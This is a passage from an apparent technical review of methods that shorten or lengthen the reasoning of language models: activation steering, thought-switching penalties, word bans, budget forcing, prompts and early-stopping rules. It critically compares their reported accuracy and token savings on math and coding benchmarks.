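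Qwen3-4B had the higher cap, so its 6.9-point gain is better evidence. The share of AIME problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 86.7%. Steering therefore made it solve problems more consistently but did not increase the number it could solve.

The region may partly represent a polished writing style, because a model that already knew the result wrote the compact derivations as final answers. Hou and colleagues also describe their source problems as the MATH training set in one place and MATH-500 in another, so the MATH-500 results may include problems used to build the region. However, the benefit extended beyond the source problems, since a region built from GSM8K raised the 1.5B model's AIME score from 17.3% to 23.3%.

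### Editing a verbal description of an activation

VERS, published by Vitenko in November 2026, builds a direction by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models where one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from that description.

Vitenko took one competition problem's trace from Qwen3-1.7B and found 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph started with doubt. The first model described the activation at each break, ending with a prediction of the text to come. He replaced that prediction with one in which the derivation continues, then compared the two reconstructions R:

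δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

VERS scales each of these differences to unit length and averages them into one direction. The edit leaves the rest of the description unchanged, so question content and position should mostly cancel out. VERS adds the direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

A test of single edits supports the idea. Adding the difference for one break, just before a paragraph starting with "Wait", lowered the rate of doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%. An edit that predicted doubt raised the rate at ordinary breaks from 8.8% to 35.1%.

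On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On 400 MATH problems, Vitenko added the VERS direction and SEAL's vector at the same positions and strength. VERS saved 29.8% of tokens and SEAL 19.5%, with no clear difference in accuracy. Linear maps fitted between models transferred the direction to larger Qwen3 models, where it saved 30% to 35% of tokens in models of up to 235 billion parameters.

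Still, VERS is not clearly more selective than a difference of means. In a test on 150 questions, both removed about 90% of the paragraphs that started with doubt. VERS shortened the median reasoning by 55%, while the difference of means shortened it by 27%, so VERS must also remove or shorten other text. On competition problems, VERS lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size.

Vitenko tried to find a direction that would spare useful checks by comparing the model's forced answer before and after each episode of doubt. Only 1.8% of episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. A direction built only from episodes that left a right answer unchanged was almost identical to one built from all episodes (cosine similarity 0.98 to 0.99), and steering with it reduced accuracy about as much.

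He then used a probe to predict useful checks and switched steering off at those points. The probe had an AUC of 0.84, but using it preserved no more accuracy than switching steering off at the same share of positions at random, and it saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%). Useful checks are so rare that most of the positions the probe flagged were probably not useful checks. At least in this model, making the direction more precise did not separate useful checks from wasteful ones.

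It is also unclear how much the descriptions contribute. The autoencoder reconstructs activations from reasoning traces about half as well as those from ordinary text, and Vitenko did not test whether handwritten descriptions would work as well. The wording also affects the directions, since five paraphrases of the replacement text gave directions with an average similarity of only 0.75.

### Decoding settings in these trials

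Four of these methods have results with sampling, but their token caps differ:

| Method | Decoding | Cap on MATH-500 | Accuracy change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability filtering | Greedy | 4,096 | +8.6 to +17.6 |
| ReflCtrl (λ = −0.96) | Sampling | 16,384 | −3.8 to −0.3 |
| Efficient region | Sampling | 16,384 or 32,768 | +0.6 to +1.1 |
| Reflection Steering (Qwen3-30B) | Sampling | 32,768 | −0.1 |
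| VERS (Qwen3-1.7B) | Sampling | 32,768 | −3.1 |

The only large gain occurred under greedy decoding with a low token cap. The efficient-region method solves three to six more of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Reflection Steering has the strongest evidence of preserving accuracy under realistic decoding, but that evidence covers only mathematics on Qwen3-30B.

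## Keeping models from abandoning lines of thought too early

Methods that suppress reflection and thought switches are based on the assumption that a model does too much of both. A model can also underthink, which means it drops good ideas too early. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* and reported the problem in R1 and in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B.

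### Promising thoughts in wrong answers

Llama 3.3 70B searched each response for phrases such as "alternatively" and checked whether each one marked a real switch in approach. The text between two switches counted as one thought. On average, wrong answers had 418% more switches than correct ones and used 225% more tokens. But the models also switched more often on harder MATH problems, so difficulty probably explains part of both differences.

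Wang and colleagues found at least one correct thought in more than 70% of wrong responses, which suggests that models that keep switching don't simply lack good ideas. To identify correct thoughts, they gave two models distilled from R1 the problem, the correct answer and each thought, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. They counted a thought as correct if either model gave it the top confidence score.

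That figure is probably too high. The judges mistakenly approved 18% of the final thoughts in a check of 55 wrong responses. If such errors are independent, a response with six bad thoughts would get at least one approval 70% of the time (1 − 0.818⁶). The judges also had the correct answer, and one of them solves far more AIME problems than QwQ-32B-Preview does, so they may have approved ideas that they could finish but QwQ-32B-Preview could not.

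The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response without a correct thought scores 0. One wrong response from QwQ-32B-Preview had 25 thoughts and 7,681 tokens. Its first thought was correct and ended at token 411, so the response scores 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946.

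The underthinking score doesn't show why a response failed. A model that worked its first idea through to the right answer and then rejected it could score as high as one that dropped the idea unfinished. A weaker model can also get a better score because it has fewer good ideas to abandon. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview but had a worse underthinking score (58.8% against 48.3%). On AIME 2024, R1 had the better score (37.0% against 65.0%), but its figure averages only eight wrong answers.

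Other researchers use "underthinking" differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to reasoning that is abnormally short or missing, whereas Wang and colleagues describe unusually long responses. In *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) even treat frequent switching as a sign of overthinking.

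### A penalty on switching words

To make models stay with an idea longer, Wang and colleagues introduced a thought-switching penalty, TIP. It lowers the scores of words such as "alternatively" by α during the first β tokens of each thought:

z′ = z − α

The experiments used a penalty of α = 3 for β = 600 tokens. If "so" and "alternatively" are the only candidates for the next token, with scores of 2 and 1, the penalty lowers the chance of "alternatively" from 27% to 2% at temperature 1. After 600 tokens, the penalty ends and the model can switch lines of thought as freely as before.

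The table shows results before and after adding the penalty, averaged over 32 responses per question:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 level 5 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
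| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

The 5.8-point gain is too large to be mostly sampling noise, though R1's one-point gain could be. QwQ-32B-Preview also solved 74.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 62.7%. But the largest gain in accuracy came with the smallest reduction in switching words, so the number of switches can't fully explain the gains.

Wang and colleagues don't report total token use with the penalty. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, re-ran TIP on four other models and found that it changed average token use by about 1% or less. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 62.1% to 58.3%.

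### How one habit can cause both overthinking and underthinking

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often write very long chains of thought for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. A constant tendency to switch approaches could explain both. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of switching after every 100 tokens. It will complete an approach that takes 200 tokens 81% of the time (0.9²), but one that takes 1,500 tokens only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). The model will usually solve an easy problem and then waste tokens trying other methods, but on a hard problem it will usually leave a good approach before finishing.

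Halving the chance of switching raises the completion rate for the long approach to 46%. But if the approach is wrong, the model uses an average of 2,000 tokens on it instead of 1,000. Suppressing every switch helps only when the current approach is sound, because the model can never recover from a wrong one.

Some experiments are consistent with this. Sheng and colleagues shortened reasoning on MMLU and on the easiest MATH-500 questions by subtracting their length vector, and performance held up. Peng and colleagues tested NoWait on AIME 2024. This method makes words such as "wait" almost impossible for a model to write. Accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points in three of four models and barely changed in the fourth. But NoWait also suppresses re-checks, so missed switches may not account for all of the losses.

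### Returning to an abandoned thought

*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to intervene only when a model abandons a promising thought. When the system detects a phrase such as "Alternatively", it sends the preceding thought to a process reward model, a separate model trained to rate reasoning steps. If the rating exceeds 0.7, the system deletes the start of the new thought, returns to the old one and inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea." It does this at most three times per problem.

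On one AIME 2025 geometry problem, QwQ-32B went through 126 thoughts and 31,812 tokens and got the wrong answer. With SmartSwitch, it returned to an early idea about the nine-point circle, a standard construction for triangles, and solved the problem in 22,580 tokens.

The reported gains are large:

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% → 40.0% | 20.0% → 36.7% | 14,974 → 13,487 |
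| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% → 66.7% | 30.0% → 53.3% | 14,663 → 14,240 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% → 76.7% | 43.3% → 53.3% | 14,129 → 14,480 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% → 76.7% | 46.7% → 66.7% | 15,375 → 13,188 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% → 86.7% | 63.3% → 73.3% | 16,924 → 15,940 |

There are good reasons to doubt the reported SmartSwitch scores. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, the distilled Qwen 32B scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, well below its 72.6% without SmartSwitch, and QwQ-32B scored 73.3%. A real effect should not depend on a 0.01 change in the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also describe every score as an average over 32 responses per question, but all ten SmartSwitch scores in the table correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30. That would almost never happen with averages over 960 responses, which suggests that each score comes from a single run. The 72.6%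 also matches the figure DeepSeek-AI published, so it may come from a different setup.

The choice of reward model also matters. On AIME 2025, the 1.5B model scored only 21.1% to 24.8% with three other reward models. Inserting the prompt at every switch, up to the same limit of three, gave 18.9%, compared with 20.0% without intervention. This fits the argument for choosing when to intervene, but the difference amounts to only a third of a problem.

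### Training a model to persist

SteadyThought changes the model's weights, so it needs no separate judge after training. To build the training data, Peng and colleagues split a model's traces into thoughts at phrases that signal a switch and at step boundaries where next-token entropy was high on both sides. They then gave the model the question and one thought, and had it continue while they almost entirely suppressed words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the continuation reached the correct answer, they used it as the preferred response and the rest of the original trace, in which the model had switched thoughts, as the rejected one.

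Training uses the following loss, where σ is the logistic function, ℓ is the average log-probability per token, and β and γ are constants:

loss = −log σ(β(ℓ_preferred − ℓ_rejected) − γ)

For the 1.5B model, β = 2 and γ = 1. If the per-token averages are −0.4 for the preferred continuation and −0.5 for the rejected one, the expression inside σ is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, and the loss is about 1.17. Making the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one lowers the loss. Averaging per token keeps length from dominating the comparison, which matters because the preferred continuations are usually much shorter.

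The table gives average accuracy over MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, with average tokens in brackets:

| Model | Original | TIP | SEAL | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 55.4% (6,682) | 55.9% (6,591) | 54.3% (5,295) | 57.3% (4,680) |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% (6,122) | 82.0% (6,046) | 82.6% (5,560) | 84.2% (4,011) |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 79.7% (5,001) | 80.9% (4,998) | 80.8% (4,917) | 82.0% (4,036) |
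| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% (5,681) | 84.9% (5,723) | 87.6% (5,112) | 87.8% (4,520) |

The token savings of 19% to 35% are more convincing than the accuracy gains. Peng and colleagues capped responses at 14,336 tokens, and the original Qwen3-8B averaged 10,895 tokens on AIME 2024, so the cap probably cut off many of its traces. Qwen3-8B's overall gain also depends heavily on LiveCodeBench, where its score rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. TIP raised the same score to 81.1% with almost no change in response length, so the original score may be unusually low for some other reason.

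The preference comparison in SteadyThought seems to improve accuracy. SteadyThought raised the 1.5B model's AIME score from 27.5% to 30.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred continuations shortened the model's traces about as much but lowered its score to between 20.8% and 22.9%.

A model trained to persist might get stuck on bad ideas. To test for this, Peng and colleagues collected traces whose first thought was wrong and had each model continue from that thought. After training, the distilled Qwen 1.5B recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. Their continuations were also about 30% shorter, so some of the improvement may come from hitting the length cap less often, but there is no sign that training made the models worse at abandoning a bad start.

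SteadyThought may correct overthinking as much as underthinking. As described, the method doesn't require the original trace to end in a wrong answer, so training can also discourage the model from switching lines of thought in cases where it switched and still succeeded.

### Activation steering that lengthens reasoning

There is much less evidence that activation steering can deepen reasoning than that it can shorten traces. Some of the best evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who steered along a thinking-speed direction and found that slower thinking slightly raised average accuracy in all four of their models. Steering away from confidence also lengthens traces, but the longer traces may contain more re-checks and switches between approaches without developing any idea further. SEAL targets switches more directly by weakening transitions, but its tests did not measure whether the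 model stayed with each approach longer.

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) built a length direction by subtracting the mean activation for GSM8K traces under 100 tokens from the mean for traces over 1,000. Adding it at every layer lengthened reasoning in three distilled models. On 200 GSM8K problems, accuracy rose by about 10 points for the 8B model and improved for the 14B model, but fell by about 10 points for the 1.5B model. On 140 of the hardest MATH problems, longer reasoning did not consistently help.

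Sun and colleagues then edited the weights to remove the short-reasoning direction from the outputs of the 2% of attention heads that contributed most to it. Averaged over ten runs, the distilled Llama 8B's GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.3% to 89.0%, while MATH-500 scores rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 points across the three models. They attribute the gains to fewer overly short traces. But the shortest fifth of Llama's GSM8K responses were already 85.8% accurate, which was above its average. The edit raised that group's accuracy to 94.0%, which accounts for only about 1.6 of the 6.7 points gained.

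Other attempts show that steering can lengthen reasoning but say little about its depth:

- *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) reports that a vector built from one pair of long and short traces can lengthen or shorten reasoning while maintaining accuracy.
- In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026), steering toward "deep thinking" lengthened reasoning and made reflection words more likely, but very strong steering broke the model's language.
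- Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, amplified selected activations in base models and inserted "wait" after sentences with many digits. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.0%, but its responses still averaged only 369 tokens.

ReBalance, introduced by Li and colleagues, can steer in either direction within one trace. It measures a step's confidence as the geometric mean of the highest next-token probability at each position. For example, a two-token step with top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. ReBalance pushes the model to commit when confidence is below a threshold and to explore when it is above, on the theory that steady high confidence means the model has settled too early. A model can also be steadily confident because it is right,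 so this signal will sometimes trigger unnecessary exploration.

ReBalance, an adaptive method, used 3% to 35% fewer tokens across four models and six mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy. A fixed push toward exploration raised accuracy on MATH-500 but increased QwQ-32B's token use by as much as 147%. To test the exploration part of ReBalance, Li and colleagues set the strength parameter for steps they classed as underthinking to zero in the distilled Qwen 1.5B. Accuracy fell from 43.9% to 39.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard problems, but barely changed on GSM8K. Raising the parameter from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 also lowered OlympiadBench accuracy, to 41.3%, and increased token use by 21%. Encouraging exploration therefore seems to help on hard problems, but only in small amounts.

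## Steering compared with forced tokens, penalties, prompts and early stopping

Activation steering requires access to a model's internals and a set of example traces. Several simpler methods also lengthen or shorten reasoning. If one of them reaches the same accuracy with the same number of tokens, there is little practical reason to steer, although steering experiments can still help explain how a model represents its reasoning.

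| Method | What it controls | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be brief | The prompt | Text only | Almost none |
| Budget forcing | When reasoning ends | Ability to edit a trace during generation | Extra tokens when it extends a trace |
| Word penalty or ban | How likely certain words are | Next-token scores | A word list for each model |
| Confidence-gated suppression | The same, but mainly when the answer looks settled | Next-token scores | Often a trial answer at each blank line |
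| Stopping rule | When reasoning ends | Text, scores or activations | Trial answers or a trained probe |
| Activation steering | Activations at chosen layers | Activations | Example traces and tuning in advance |

Steering takes little extra compute once the vector exists. Chen and colleagues timed SEAL on 50 MATH-500 problems with the distilled Qwen 1.5B. With steering, the model generated slightly more tokens per second, and the average time per problem fell from 113 to 70 seconds because the traces were shorter.

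### Appending "Wait" or ending the reasoning

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from a Gemini reasoning model, then controlled how long the new model reasoned. When a trace reached a set limit, they inserted the token that ends the reasoning. To lengthen a trace, they blocked that token when the model tried to stop and appended "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", and the added "Wait" leads it to recount and find three.

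Budget forcing raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The gains leveled off after six forced continuations, and blocking the ending token too often could send the model into loops. The choice of appended word made little difference. With two continuations, "Wait" scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, one problem more than "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all, which each scored 50.0%. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports larger gains from a specially trained token, but that adds a training stage.

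In the *s1* experiments, accuracy also rose with the number of reasoning tokens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that this trend comes mostly from cutting traces short. Lower token limits reduced accuracy in all four models tested, including two ordinary instruction-tuned models.

Appending "Wait" had much less effect. The distilled Qwen 32B scored 77.8% on AIME 2024 with zero, one or two additions, and each addition left about 98% of its answers unchanged. After the second "Wait", it repeated its previous response word for word in 56% of cases. The *s1* model's accuracy fluctuated after more than four additions because it kept changing its answer to a single problem. For the models other than *s1*, Wu added "Wait" to the model's output and sent the whole conversation back, which may cause more repetition than interrupting the model before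 it answers.

An experiment that steers a model toward more backtracking could use budget forcing as a control, to check that the vector does more than a single inserted word. Inserted text can be effective. When Cheng and colleagues added a confident sentence to a trace, the model stopped reasoning more often than when they steered one token.

### Penalizing or banning reflection words

A logit penalty lowers the scores of chosen words before the model picks its next token. The thought-switching penalty does this for a limited number of tokens, while NoWait bans the words throughout the trace. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) compiled the NoWait list from QwQ-32B's traces on AIME 2025, a benchmark they also used to test the method, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Besides "wait" and "hmm", the list includes "but", "check", "maybe",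 "another" and "now". The ban covers every token that contains a listed word, except those removed by hand, such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"). Many of the listed words also have ordinary uses, so the ban affects more than reflection.

The table gives accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in token count in brackets. Wang and colleagues used five runs and a cap of 32,768 tokens.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
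|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

Accuracy moved in both directions on these small benchmarks, so there is no clear loss. Smaller Qwen3 models lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models are distilled, while Qwen3-32B is RL-trained, so Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend more on these words. But the distilled models are also smaller, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

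Banning words such as "wait" and "alternatively" doesn't stop reflection. In one NoWait trace, Qwen3-32B still checked its solution by substituting it back into both original equations. Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a penalty on such words and found that penalized models wrote more reworded reflections and thought switches than unpenalized ones, while SEAL reduced both.

That count covers only the reworded steps, though. If the penalty turns "Wait, let me verify this" into "Let me verify this", the count goes up even though the total amount of reflection hasn't changed. We would therefore expect any penalty to raise this count, and the increase doesn't show how much reflection remained overall.

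The benchmark results are closer than the rewording might suggest. These are MATH-500 scores, with average tokens in brackets:

| Model and decoding | No intervention | Penalty on both kinds of words | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, greedy | 67.0% (4,526) | 76.6% (3,340) | 78.0% (3,154) |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, greedy | 85.8% (3,389) | 87.4% (2,807) | 89.4% (2,661) |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, sampling | 79.9% (4,021) | 80.3% (3,218) | 81.6% (2,976) |
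| Distilled Qwen 7B, sampling | 89.7% (3,334) | 90.3% (2,831) | 91.3% (2,695) |
| QwQ-32B, sampling | 91.1% (3,650) | 92.1% (3,150) | 92.5% (3,160) |

Under greedy decoding, SEAL improved the 1.5B model's score by 11 points and the penalty improved it by 9.6. For QwQ-32B under sampling, the two methods' scores differed by two problems out of 500, and they used nearly the same number of tokens. SEAL's lead was larger on LiveCodeBench coding problems. Under sampling, it scored 4.0 points higher than the penalty there for the 1.5B model, 2.5 for the 7B model and 1.3 for QwQ-32B.

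The two methods may do much the same thing on mathematics, since SEAL's vector works equally well there when built only from steps that begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively".

### Suppressing reflection only when the answer looks settled

Banning "wait" at every step also removes useful checks. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore blocks the word only when the model gives it a low probability, because reflections that merely confirm earlier work tend to open with less likely words than other reflections do. Thresholds of up to 0.3 shortened the output while maintaining performance. The method needs only the next-token probabilities.

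Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, use a more direct test, which they call CGRS. At each blank line, the model writes a trial answer on the side. The method averages the entropy H of the next-token probabilities over that answer and converts it to a certainty score, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary:

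C = 1 − H / log V

It then blocks words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" with probability

p = max(0, (C − δ) / (1 − δ))

The threshold δ is 0.9. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, log V is about 11.9. If H is 0.3, then C is 0.975 and p is 0.75, so CGRS blocks the words three-quarters of the time.

This gate is looser than a threshold of 0.9 suggests. If the model were evenly split between two one-token answers, H would be 0.69 and C would be 0.94, so CGRS would still block reflection 42% of the time. Longer answers can lower the average entropy further because they include nearly certain tokens such as closing brackets.

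Huang and colleagues compared CGRS with two prompts and two stopping rules. TALE tells the model to stay within a token budget, and NoThinking tells it to skip the reasoning. Dynasor stops when successive trial answers agree, and DEER stops when the model gives a confident trial answer at a word such as "Wait". The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, with average tokens saved in brackets:

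| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| TALE | 65.2% (33%) | 77.2% (17%) |
| NoThinking | 56.7% (75%) | 61.0% (70%) |
| Dynasor | 70.4% (24%) | 75.2% (23%) |
| DEER | 68.0% (43%) | 68.2% (42%) |
| CGRS | 72.5% (38%) | 75.9% (29%) |

CGRS was more accurate than Dynasor and saved more tokens with both models. DEER saved more tokens than CGRS but lost about seven points of accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, TALE was the most accurate method but saved the fewest tokens, so it isn't clear whether TALE or CGRS is better. The output lengths probably don't include the trial answers, which CGRS generates at every blank line.

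Stopping rules can also be competitive with steering, as Dynasor was against the head-editing method CREST on MATH-500. Stopping rules based on probes need access to the model's activations, as steering does.

### Asking a model to be brief

Prompt instructions are the easiest method to apply, but reasoning models follow them inconsistently. When Muennighoff and colleagues put a token limit in the prompt, their model stayed within it in only 40% of test runs because it couldn't count tokens reliably. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total length stayed similar.

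Other models also missed their targets. Huang and colleagues set TALE's token budget to the length of CGRS's outputs, which would have cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 29%, but TALE cut it by only 17%. In Wang and colleagues' tests of QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME 2024, a token-budget prompt cut token use by 3% and scored 46.7%, while NoWait cut it by 36% and scored 42.0%.

*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a deadline from the difficulty of the question and interrupts the trace at least every 250 tokens to tell the model how many tokens it has used and how many remain. At the deadline, it forces an answer. The method doesn't need activations, but it does need to insert text during generation and constrain the final answer.

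Setting a deadline and forcing an answer cut excess tokens, those beyond the length of the shortest correct answer from any tested model, by 76% to 91%. Accuracy fell from 94% to 80% for QwQ-32B and from 92% to 80% for the distilled Llama 8B, but rose from 50% to 80% for the distilled Qwen 1.5B. All five models tested scored between 79% and 81%, so accuracy under this method may depend more on the deadline and the forced answer than on the model's own ability.

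*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares a prompt directly with steering, using the distilled Qwen 1.5B on MATH-500:

| Method | Accuracy | Average words | Reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt ("use less reflection") | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| Vector made from the prompt | 61.0% | 1,604 | 39.4 |
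| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Stability-filtered vector | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

The prompt removed 38% of the reflection keywords and raised accuracy about half as much as SEAL did, which counts against Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that reflection is hard to control through prompts. The best evidence for steering is that SEAL scored 6.2 points higher than the prompt at almost the same average length. However, the 4,096-token cap alone could explain this gap, because two methods with the same average length can have different numbers of traces that hit the cap.

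Zhuang and colleagues also tuned the two methods unequally, trying only a few prompts but testing SEAL at several strengths. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, SEAL scored 42.6% at the chosen strength and 25.8% at a fifth of that strength, compared with 18.2% for the unsteered model. Testing only one badly chosen strength would have made steering look weak, and a badly chosen prompt can likewise understate how well prompting works.

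Nobody can search all possible prompts or steering methods, so *Beyond Prompt Engineering* converts a prompt into a vector by subtracting the activations without the prompt from those with it. For safety instructions in Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary chat model, these vectors worked better than the prompts they came from, but in the stability study the vector made from the prompt had almost no effect. With conversion, both methods start from the same wording, but researchers can adjust the strength of a vector in a way they can't adjust a prompt.

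### How much better stopping could save

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, estimated the best result a stopping rule could achieve for six models on mathematics, science and coding questions. Comparing two stopping rules with each other doesn't show how far either is from this limit.

They used a measurement called step-wise truncation probing. It divides a finished trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens, cuts the trace after each step, and has the model write 16 answers from that point. The share of correct answers is P(k) after step k, and L(k) is the number of reasoning tokens kept. If k* is the earliest point with the highest accuracy and n is the last step, two quantities describe overthinking:

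overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

Suppose accuracy is 25% after 1,000 tokens, 75% after 2,000, and 50% at the end of a 5,000-token trace. The overthinking ratio is 60%, and the accuracy degradation is 25 points. Across 92,448 traces, the averages were 64.3% and 9.03 points. The two measures don't rise together. MATH-500 had the highest overthinking ratio (78.8%) but lost only 1.8 points of accuracy, while GPQA-Diamond lost 17.0.

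Sampling 16 answers at each point in a trace measures accuracy more precisely than forcing a single answer, but choosing the highest of many noisy measurements still exaggerates the loss from further reasoning. If a model's true accuracy is 50% at all 20 points in a trace, each measurement has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 23 percentage points too high on average. The trace would appear to show serious overthinking even though the extra reasoning did no harm. The bias is smaller when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Guan and colleagues found that the measured degradation fell from 11.07 percentage points with four answers per point to 9.03 with 16, so it would probably fall further with more answers.

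They then used the measurements to find the highest accuracy possible for each average token budget. The resulting curve is a Pareto frontier, meaning that no choice available to that type of method gives higher accuracy for the same budget. They calculated one for each of three types:

| Type of method | Choice | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Reason fully or not at all, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
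| Fixed budget | A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

Full reasoning scored 72.3%. The order of the three frontiers is guaranteed, because a token limit can be zero or unlimited, and separate stopping points can reproduce any shared limit. The finding is the distances between them, which suggest that the best stopping point depends heavily on the individual trace.

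A practical system could not reach these frontiers, because they depend on choosing stopping points after seeing which answers were correct. The same noisy measurements also determine both the choice and the score. Early exit has the most points to choose from, so its 81% is probably the most inflated.

Guan and colleagues also tested one published method of each type over a range of settings, and all three fell below their frontiers. For early exit they used ThinkBrake, which stops the reasoning when the ending token's score is close enough to that of the most likely alternative. The token counts don't include the computation needed for such signals.

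This benchmark cuts recorded traces at different points, so it can't evaluate steering. Steering, word penalties and prompts change the text itself, so researchers would have to generate new traces at every setting.

### Comparing curves instead of single settings

Each of these methods has a setting that trades accuracy for tokens, such as a steering strength, a penalty or a deadline. A single setting gives one point on that method's curve. Here are invented results for two methods:

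| Average tokens | Steering | Word penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 89% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 84% |

The penalty is more accurate than steering at 2,000 tokens, so it is the better choice for a user who needs short answers. If a paper reported only steering at 3,000 tokens and the penalty at 2,000, steering would look five points more accurate, and readers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the method or the extra tokens. The full curves let readers compare the methods at the same number of tokens.

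A fair test would give every method the same tuning effort. Researchers would try equal numbers of vectors and strengths, word lists and penalties, or prompt wordings, and choose among them on problems not used in the final test. All methods would then run with the same sampling settings, over several seeds, and with a token cap high enough for nearly every trace to finish. Otherwise, a method could gain accuracy just by breaking loops or avoiding truncation. Researchers would compare the methods at equal token counts, including tokens used for trial answers, inserted reminders and any separate model that estimates difficulty.

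The comparison between SEAL and the word penalty on QwQ-32B comes closest to meeting these conditions. Chen and colleagues used sampling for both methods and tried several strengths of each, and the average lengths differed by only ten tokens. The comparison covers only one point on each curve, where SEAL scored 0.4 percentage points higher on mathematics.

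## Sparse autoencoder studies of reasoning features

To build a steering vector from a difference of means, researchers first have to choose a behavior and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it could reveal behaviors that nobody thought to look for. Its encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

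f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training keeps most feature strengths at zero. If backtracking passages share a direction whatever their wording, giving that direction its own feature can let the SAE represent them with fewer nonzero strengths. A feature for the word "wait" can also reduce the number of nonzero strengths.

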